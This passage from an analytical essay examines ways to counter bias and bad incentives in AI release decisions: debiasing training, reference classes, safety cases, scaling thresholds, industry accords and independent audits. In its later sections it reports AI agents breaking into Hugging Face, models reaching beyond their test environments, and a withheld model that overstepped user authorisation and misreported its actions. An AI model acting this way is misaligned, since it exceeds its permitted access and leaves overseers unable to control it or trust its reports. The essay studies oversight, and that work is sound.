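Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*) tested whether training to reduce bias still works when nobody reminds people about bias. They offered business students in Paris a detective video game that gave each player feedback on their own biased decisions. The students also had to solve a case for one of their courses, and 182 of the 290 in the analysis had played the game beforehand. Nobody told them the game and the case were connected.

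The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch *Challenger*. Students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. A graph of past failures seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

Trained students chose to race less often than untrained students (58.8% versus 72.2%). The printed version, *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), describes trained students as 29% less likely to race, but these rates imply 19%. The abstract on the journal's website, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, now gives 19%. The effect was about as strong in students who had trained more than six weeks earlier.

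The students picked their own training dates, so better decision makers may have come early. To check, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 50 students who had trained within a day before or after the case. The difference was even larger, 50% against 85.7%, though the sample was small and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. If five of them had voted independently, the majority would have chosen to race about 66% of the time, more often than one student would alone. A majority vote improves a decision only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

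*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, which is closer to judging AI disasters. The analysts and a group of master's students received a short lecture and a version of the same racing case. The training took about 40 minutes. The 56 analysts with usable answers showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, and both groups improved.

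Everyone received the training, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. On average, the analysts' answers still showed bias on more than a third of the questions. Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person, and this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. A committee therefore can't rely on its members to know which of them need training. Scopelliti and Morewedge worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

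Longer courses may reduce bias more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) found that several biases were much smaller in students who had taken a semester-long class than in other philosophy students, up to 16 months later. The class did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

### Forecasting from similar projects

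Planners usually estimate a project's cost by adding up the costs of its parts. To counter the planning fallacy, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, recommends starting with what similar projects actually cost, a method called reference class forecasting. He and his colleagues found that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. Guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004 would raise a £100 million rail estimate to £140 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £157 million for an 80% chance.

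Roy-Stang and Davies warn that AI developers may likewise neglect the success rates of similar projects. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and withdrawn one. A committee considering the next update could have started with a roughly 20% chance of withdrawal, then adjusted it for how that update differed from the earlier ones. Five cases are very few, but the estimate would have made it harder to treat an update as routine.

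The method works poorly for disasters that have never happened, and averages can mislead when a few losses are far larger than the rest. In a 2011 study of 1,471 computing projects, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six overran by about 200% on average, which more than accounts for the overall average. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have had too much money for most projects and far too little for the worst.

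### Calibration training and expert estimates

Calibration training, which gives people feedback on how often their predictions come true, only partly corrects overprecision. After Alpert and Raiffa gave their students feedback, around a fifth of the true answers still fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. Those forecasts were about ordinary political and economic events, so they provide little evidence about whether training helps people distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

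Researchers can also combine the estimates of several experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke asks experts for ranges on questions whose answers he knows, then gives more weight to those who do well. In 2017, Cooke and Abigail Colson published a comparison of 33 studies, in which the weighted estimates usually performed better than a simple average. Other researchers use the Delphi method, in which experts make private estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise.

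In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues applied structured estimates to AI by having experts use a model's results on a hacking test to estimate the probability of real harm. Later that year, some of the same researchers extended the work to nine kinds of cyberattack, using language models as simulated experts alongside people. A committee can use these studies to see which step of an attack its estimate depends on. But nobody can yet check the estimates against outcomes, and experts may agree only because they share a wrong assumption.

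### Safety cases and the people who attack them

A written safety case lets other people look for gaps in a company's reasoning. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 illustrates her point. It caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the 2009 Nimrod Review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for some 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved.

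Defenders of safety cases reply that a company can assign other people to argue against its safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest pairing each safety case with a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the AI system is dangerous. This is a way of considering the opposite, with the advantage that the second team doesn't have to change its mind. It would probably work best if the team got credit for finding flaws and did not report to the people who wanted to launch.

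### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before it builds a model, a company can decide which test results would require stronger safeguards or a halt. It has not yet spent the money or promised customers anything, so sunk costs and motivated reasoning should have less influence. Thresholds are firmer when they are based on measured results rather than estimates, because a rule against accepting a risk above 0.1% won't stop a committee that has persuaded itself the risk is 0.05%.

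Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

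Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

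The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought specific commitments had been a mistake and the company should set ambitious goals instead.

Anthropic's argument about its rivals may be correct, but any company in a race can make it, and Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. In its favor, Anthropic changed the rule openly and before reaching the levels with the hardest requirements. The earlier policy had also pushed Anthropic to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

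However, a company that can rewrite its own threshold is not really bound by it, and Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by May 26. A more promising feature of version 3.0 is the commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident its main rivals are taking the same precautions. These reduce what the company loses by being careful, but someone has to verify what the rivals are doing.

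### OpenAI's decisions to withhold and release

In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, including whether it stayed within what users had authorized and whether it accurately reported its actions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

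Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training the model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

The decision is evidence that companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. But it came about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another failure would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI, so caution may have been in its interest.

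In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. The release would be consistent with that rule if OpenAI had done so, which means the threshold requires more protection rather than limiting what the company may release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, with safeguards off, the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This result supports OpenAI's rating but does not show how much of this ability customers could use. That depends on how well the safeguards work, which is again a matter of judgment.

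### Near-miss reports and outside auditors

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. In return, the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. This gives staff a reason to report near misses that an organization might otherwise never hear about. AI companies have begun to disclose incidents too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reported models that reached beyond their test environments. But as long as each company chooses what to publish, the company that discloses its incidents most honestly may seem more dangerous than the others.

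The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) calls for outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an independent auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. In December they accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

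| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts this with his June order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

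Who chooses and pays an auditor can greatly affect how truthfully the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Under the Accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

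People may undervalue independent reviews of their own work. Dillon and colleagues asked ten NASA project managers to rate how useful various methods were for making decisions about risk. Independent reviews averaged 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for brainstorming sessions, which can include premortems. Managers commonly thought that the main value of a review came from preparing for it. Anthropic's experience partly supports this view, since its staff found a fourth security incident while gathering files for METR. But METR then identified weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, and the company had not resolved these by itself.

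### Methods that work against bad incentives

In the earlier example, where success gains 1 and failure loses 999, a committee estimated the chance of failure at 0.05% when it was actually 0.5%. If a premortem or better training corrected the estimate, a company that bore the whole loss would cancel the release, but one that bore only 5% of the loss would still go ahead. A company would have to bear at least 20% of the loss before the corrected estimate led it to cancel.

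Better judgment can even lead to a worse decision when incentives are bad. The second company breaks even at a failure risk of about 2%. If the true risk is 1% but the company believes it is 3%, it will hold the system back. Once it learns the true figure, it will release the system, with an expected value of −9 for everyone combined.

Premortems, debiasing training, reference classes and expert estimates therefore help mainly when errors of judgment cause bad release decisions. Considering the opposite may also help when interests have distorted people's sincere beliefs, as it did in the lawsuit experiment. A safety case adds little protection against bad incentives if the company that writes it also decides whether it is good enough.

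Thresholds and audits can work in either case if someone outside the company can enforce the threshold or choose the auditor. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would change the incentives directly. The New York Times reported that two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, a premortem would have told the executives little they did not already know, but an auditor with the power to stop the tests might have prevented the attack.
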